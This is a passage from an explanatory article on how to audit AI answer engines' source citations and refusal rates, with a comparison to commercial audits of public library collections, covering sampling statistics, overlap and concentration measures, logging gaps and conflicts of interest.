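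Mehri and colleagues sent ChatGPT 100 queries, repeating each one three times on each of 12 occasions over six days. The cited websites overlapped by 0.304 between requests on the same occasion and by 0.279 between requests on different days. Nearly all of the apparent day-to-day change was therefore also present within a single occasion. The researchers run a company that sells such measurements, which gives them a reason to stress how difficult measurement is. But *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a 45-day study of four engines with much the same result.

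How many runs an auditor needs depends on what they want to know. In Busch-Geertsema's test, two answers to the same question named different first items 32% of the time. Other researchers had recommended eight runs. That was almost always enough to identify the item an engine most often put first if that item led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points. If the lead was ten points or less, eight runs identified it only about half the time, and 25 runs only 60% of the time. An auditor who finds a lead that small should report both items' shares and not say which one is ahead.

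Repeating a question also turns up sources that earlier runs missed. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) ran each prompt ten times and checked how many of all the cited websites fewer runs would have found. This makes the larger samples look more complete than they are, because nine of the ten runs are bound to give results similar to all ten. The ten runs may also have missed websites that an eleventh would find. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) therefore separates the share of known sources that a sample finds from estimates of how many remain unseen.

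### What does it mean to find nothing?

Suppose a library asks its research assistant 300 questions and gets no refusals. The true refusal rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent questions without one. Statisticians usually treat anything less likely than that as implausible. The highest plausible rate for *n* questions is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

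which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Independent questions without a refusal | Highest plausible refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

Users of Ex Libris's Research Assistant ran more than 90,000 searches a week in late 2025, so even a 1% refusal rate would mean about 900 refusals a week.

The questions also have to be independent. If the 300 are 30 questions asked ten times each, and the filter always treats the same wording the same way, the library has tested only 30 cases and the limit is 10%. The library also can't learn from 300 questions about gardening whether the filter blocks "lynching".

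### Records and labels

Each saved answer needs a date, the engine's name, the model and settings if the company reveals them, and a note of whether it came from the public app or the developer interface. Without these, nobody can tell later whether the engine improved or the auditor tested a different product.

Failed queries need a different label from answers that cite no sources. If a connection breaks and the auditor records that the engine cited nothing, every source will seem to have disappeared and come back the next day. Answers written without a web search also need their own label. Excluding them gives the share of search-based answers that cite a newspaper, while including them gives the share of all answers that do. Both figures are useful, but they aren't comparable.

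Auditors then sort the sources by type, quality or political leaning, usually with software. These tools vary widely in accuracy. Two people checked the lists a language model had extracted from 180 of Busch-Geertsema's answers and found mistakes affecting the full list in 1.1% of them. In a smaller check for *Location, Location, Generation*, only 29 of 36 extractions of recommended businesses were completely correct.

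A classifier's errors matter most when they are more common for one group of sources than another. Suppose an engine cites 100 local websites and 100 national ones, and five in each group are unreliable. A classifier that catches all ten but also wrongly flags 10% of the good local sites and 1% of the good national ones will label about 15% of the local sites and 6% of the national ones unreliable. The difference comes entirely from the classifier. An auditor can detect this by having people check a random sample from each group without seeing the classifier's labels.

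### Overlap and concentration

The simplest way to compare two engines is Jaccard overlap, which Grossman and colleagues used to compare AI Overviews with ordinary results. If two engines cite five websites each and share two, they cite eight distinct websites altogether, so their overlap is 2/8, or 0.25.

The overlap score can be low simply because one list is longer than the other. If one engine cites five websites and the other cites the same five plus 35 more, the overlap is only 5/40, or 0.125. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports a similar gap in practice, with medians of five to seven citations per answer for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 36 to 40 for Gemini. It helps to report the share of the shorter list that also appears in the longer one, which is 100% in this example. The auditor must also say whether a source means a website or a page, since two engines can cite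 the BBC without citing the same article.

A low overlap between two engines' sources doesn't mean much until the auditor knows how much each engine's own sources overlap when the same question is repeated. Suppose that repeat overlap is 0.40 for one engine and 0.30 for the other, while the overlap between the two engines is 0.25. The average for repeats is 0.35, so switching engines lowers the overlap by 0.10. An auditor who reported only that the engines differed on 75% of their sources would be blaming the companies for a lot of ordinary randomness.

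Busch-Geertsema and colleagues made this correction, using a measure of agreement between ordered lists of items. Switching engines lowered agreement by 0.18 on average. The drop was more than twice as large for open-ended questions as for the most clear-cut ones. In some cases the engines differed completely. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala, a buffalo race, first every time, while Perplexity never mentioned it in 50 runs for each country.

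To measure how heavily an engine relies on a few sources, economists' usual index of market concentration works well. It squares each source's share of the citations and adds up the results. If three websites receive 30%, 20% and 10% of the citations and another forty receive 1% each, the index is

0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 40 × 0.01² = 0.144

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally cited sources that would produce the same concentration. For this engine, which cites 43 websites, that number is about seven.

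The index doesn't account for who owns the websites. If the sites with 20% and 10% belong to the same company, they should count as one source with 30%. The index then rises to 0.184, equivalent to between five and six equal sources. An auditor who didn't know that a network of campaign sites like the Kalamazoo Beacon had a common owner would count them as several independent sources.

All these figures need a margin of error that allows for differences between days as well as between questions. Suppose an auditor asks 10,000 questions on a day when part of the engine's index is broken. A margin calculated only from the number of questions will be tiny, but the next day's figure may be well outside it. Mehri and colleagues show that asking more questions makes this problem worse, because the margin keeps shrinking while the variation between days stays the same.

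### Pages read and pages cited

Everything so far relies on the citations users see, which are an incomplete record of what the engine retrieved. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the pages each model visited with those it cited, using logs of nearly 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. The logs came from a website where people compare AI systems.

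| Models | Median pages visited | Median pages cited | Answers with no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| Google's Gemini | 4 | 0 | 92% |
| Perplexity's Sonar | 10 | 5 | 11% |

These models are old and the answers came through the developer API, so the rates don't describe what app users see now. But they show how badly a log could mislead an auditor. Judging by its log, GPT-4o seems to credit every page it reads. Strauss and colleagues think OpenAI had removed most of the uncited pages from the log, because 7% of the links in GPT-4o's answers weren't in it and because ChatGPT's website showed far more visits in a few informal tests. If they are right, OpenAI would have got the best score while disclosing the least. But the missing links could also have come from the model's training.

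Some researchers call the gap between pages visited and pages cited "exploitation" of the websites. That word is too strong to apply to every case, since a librarian who looks through ten books and recommends five hasn't wronged the other five authors. The researchers also had to assume that every page in the log was relevant. The gap still matters to an auditor because it hides where a bias comes from.

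Suppose an engine's answers cite four national newspapers for every local one. It may have retrieved five of each and dropped most of the local ones when writing, or it may have retrieved eight national newspapers and two local ones and kept half of each. The ratio of citations is the same in both cases, but the company needs to fix the writing step in the first case and the search in the second.

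Looking only at cited pages can even create patterns that don't exist. Suppose an engine cites any page that comes from a famous website or closely matches the question, and that a website's fame is unrelated to how well its pages match. Every cited page from an obscure website will be a close match, while many from famous websites won't be. An auditor who saw only the citations would conclude that obscure websites have more relevant pages. Collecting more citations wouldn't correct this, because they would still exclude pages that are neither from famous websites nor close matches.

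Some answers have no citations to examine. In May 2026, Tannenbaum asked a ChatGPT model 16 questions ten times each, and four of the questions never produced a citation. The answers could still recommend well-known companies, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the names came from training or from an unreported search.

Strauss and colleagues propose that engines keep a standard record of each search, with a fixed identifier and a relevance score for every page. The identifier could be a hash, a code calculated from the page's address, so that an auditor can tell whether two records refer to the same page. An auditor could then list every page the model received, see which ones it cited and compare the scores of the pages it used with those it didn't. This would show whether a page was missing from an answer because the search didn't return it or because the model didn't use it. Software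 for keeping such records already exists. The record wouldn't explain why one page scored higher than another, and it wouldn't include pages that never got into the index.

### Who can see the records?

Auditors have four main ways to get their evidence.

| Method | What an auditor can learn | What is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | How the engine answers chosen questions | Pages it retrieved but didn't cite; answers tailored to real users |
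| Donated user data | What real people asked and were shown | People who wouldn't volunteer; pages it retrieved but didn't cite |
| Company logs | Which pages the engine retrieved and how it ranked them | Anything the company leaves out |
| Access required by law | Internal data that the company wouldn't volunteer | Anything outside the law's scope |

Most published audits test systems from the outside because this doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. Reidsma tested Summon this way, and in his conference talk *Auditing algorithms in commercial discovery tools* (2018), he discussed how to do so without violating vendors' terms of service. An auditor who sends tens of thousands of automated questions also has to consider those terms.

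Donated data come from people who agree to share their searches, like the 900 Americans whose browsing Pew studied. These data are the best evidence of what users see. But people may not want to share their questions about an illness or a divorce, which are among the searches where the choice of sources matters most.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires very large search engines to undergo independent audits and to give approved researchers internal data on request. A company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets. Once these rules apply to ChatGPT's search, researchers may be able to get the list of pages it retrieved. If the EU's designation covers only retrieval, though, they may not be able to get data on how the model used those pages. Outside testers can study how the model uses sources in its answers but can't see the list of pages it retrieved, so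 the two methods would work well together.

A regulator could combine outside testing with access to company logs. It could ask an AI system 1,000 questions without identifying itself, save the answers, and then demand the company's logs for those questions. If a page appeared in an answer but not in the log, the regulator would know that one of the two records was wrong. Announcing the test beforehand would give the company time to prepare.

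### Audits that libraries can buy

Public libraries in the United States have been buying automated audits of their collections since 2021. A company compares a library's catalog with its own database and reports how many of the books represent groups such as Black, Indigenous or disabled people. For *Algorithms in the Stacks* (2025), Walsh, Franklin Rey and colleagues surveyed 99 library workers, interviewed 14 and studied the products of three book distributors, Baker & Taylor, Ingram and OverDrive.

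Checking only the children's section by hand can take months, while Ingram promised audit results for a whole collection in two weeks. Nine in ten respondents who rated such audits on speed found them effective. Some libraries also used the results to defend themselves against accusations of stocking extreme books.

That defense used other libraries as the standard, since some of the reports compared a collection with the average public library's. A library can match the average and still have a narrow collection. Walsh and colleagues cite a study that found white writers wrote more than 95% of the most widely held books published by mainstream American publishers between 1950 and 2018. Similarly, the sources an answer engine selects may match the eligible pool and still be narrow.

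The audits' labels caused more trouble. One audit tagged *What Really Happened in Wuhan*, an Australian journalist's book on the origins of COVID-19, as "Asian Interest". A librarian who wanted nonfiction about Indigenous and Middle Eastern people got mostly cookbooks. A librarian serving a Tribal Nation complained that the companies treated a book about Cherokee experience as relevant to the Mandan people of North Dakota. Another library wanted to know how well it served its growing Bengali community, but the commercial audits had no category for that.

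The results of an audit can depend on which subject labels it uses. The publisher's subject codes for Toni Morrison's *Beloved* are for literary and popular fiction, with none for slavery or African Americans, while its Library of Congress headings cover both. The publisher's codes for Alison Bechdel's *Fun Home* include LGBTQ+ comics, but none of its Library of Congress headings refer to sexuality. An audit that relied on only one of these systems would miss one of the books and wrongly count it as absent from the collection.

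Librarians had trouble finding such mistakes because only OverDrive gave libraries the full list of subject codes it used. In the survey, 40% of respondents trusted the commercial audits less than audits by a library's own staff. Most of the others trusted the commercial audits as much or more, possibly because library staff had little time to do their own.

The companies that audited library collections for gaps also sold books to fill them. Ingram charged up to $4,200 for an audit and supplied a list of its own titles to buy. Half of the respondents were at least somewhat concerned about this conflict of interest. One respondent was not concerned because the library's auditor, collectionHQ, "does not sell books", but collectionHQ was owned by Baker & Taylor, the largest book supplier to American libraries.

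The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for all libraries. But NewsGuard and some other companies that audit answer engines have a similar conflict of interest. Buyers should ask auditors for their questions, saved answers and rules for labeling sources, and be wary of any auditor who won't supply them.

### After the first audit

An audit of an answer engine goes out of date quickly. The survey of research describes a comparison of 4,706 queries in which only 18% of the pages cited in AI Overviews overlapped after two months, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. An auditor who repeats the same questions every month and keeps the answers will build the kind of dated record that Knowlton had. Some of the questions should be new each time, because people start asking about new things.

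Personalization is harder to account for. Most audits use anonymous accounts, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested from one place at one time and didn't measure personalization. Yet personalization can change the result. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) audited brand bias using Italian queries from Rome. Telling the model about the user reduced its bias toward popular brands for all three invented users, though one of the reductions could have been chance. Invented users are an easy way to test whether personalization matters, but they lack the months of history that a real account may have, so data donated by real users would be a useful check on them.

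Companies may also adjust their systems to the audit's questions. Ex Libris blocked individual search results that librarians complained about, and an engine's owner could do the same for every question in a published audit. The auditor can guard against this by publishing half of the questions and keeping the other half secret. If the share of good sources rises by 20 percentage points on the published questions and by two on the secret ones, the company has mostly fixed its results for the published questions.

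Outsiders can't check whether secret audit questions were fair. Auditors could publish the questions after each round and write new ones for the next, which would let other people check the work, though always one round late.
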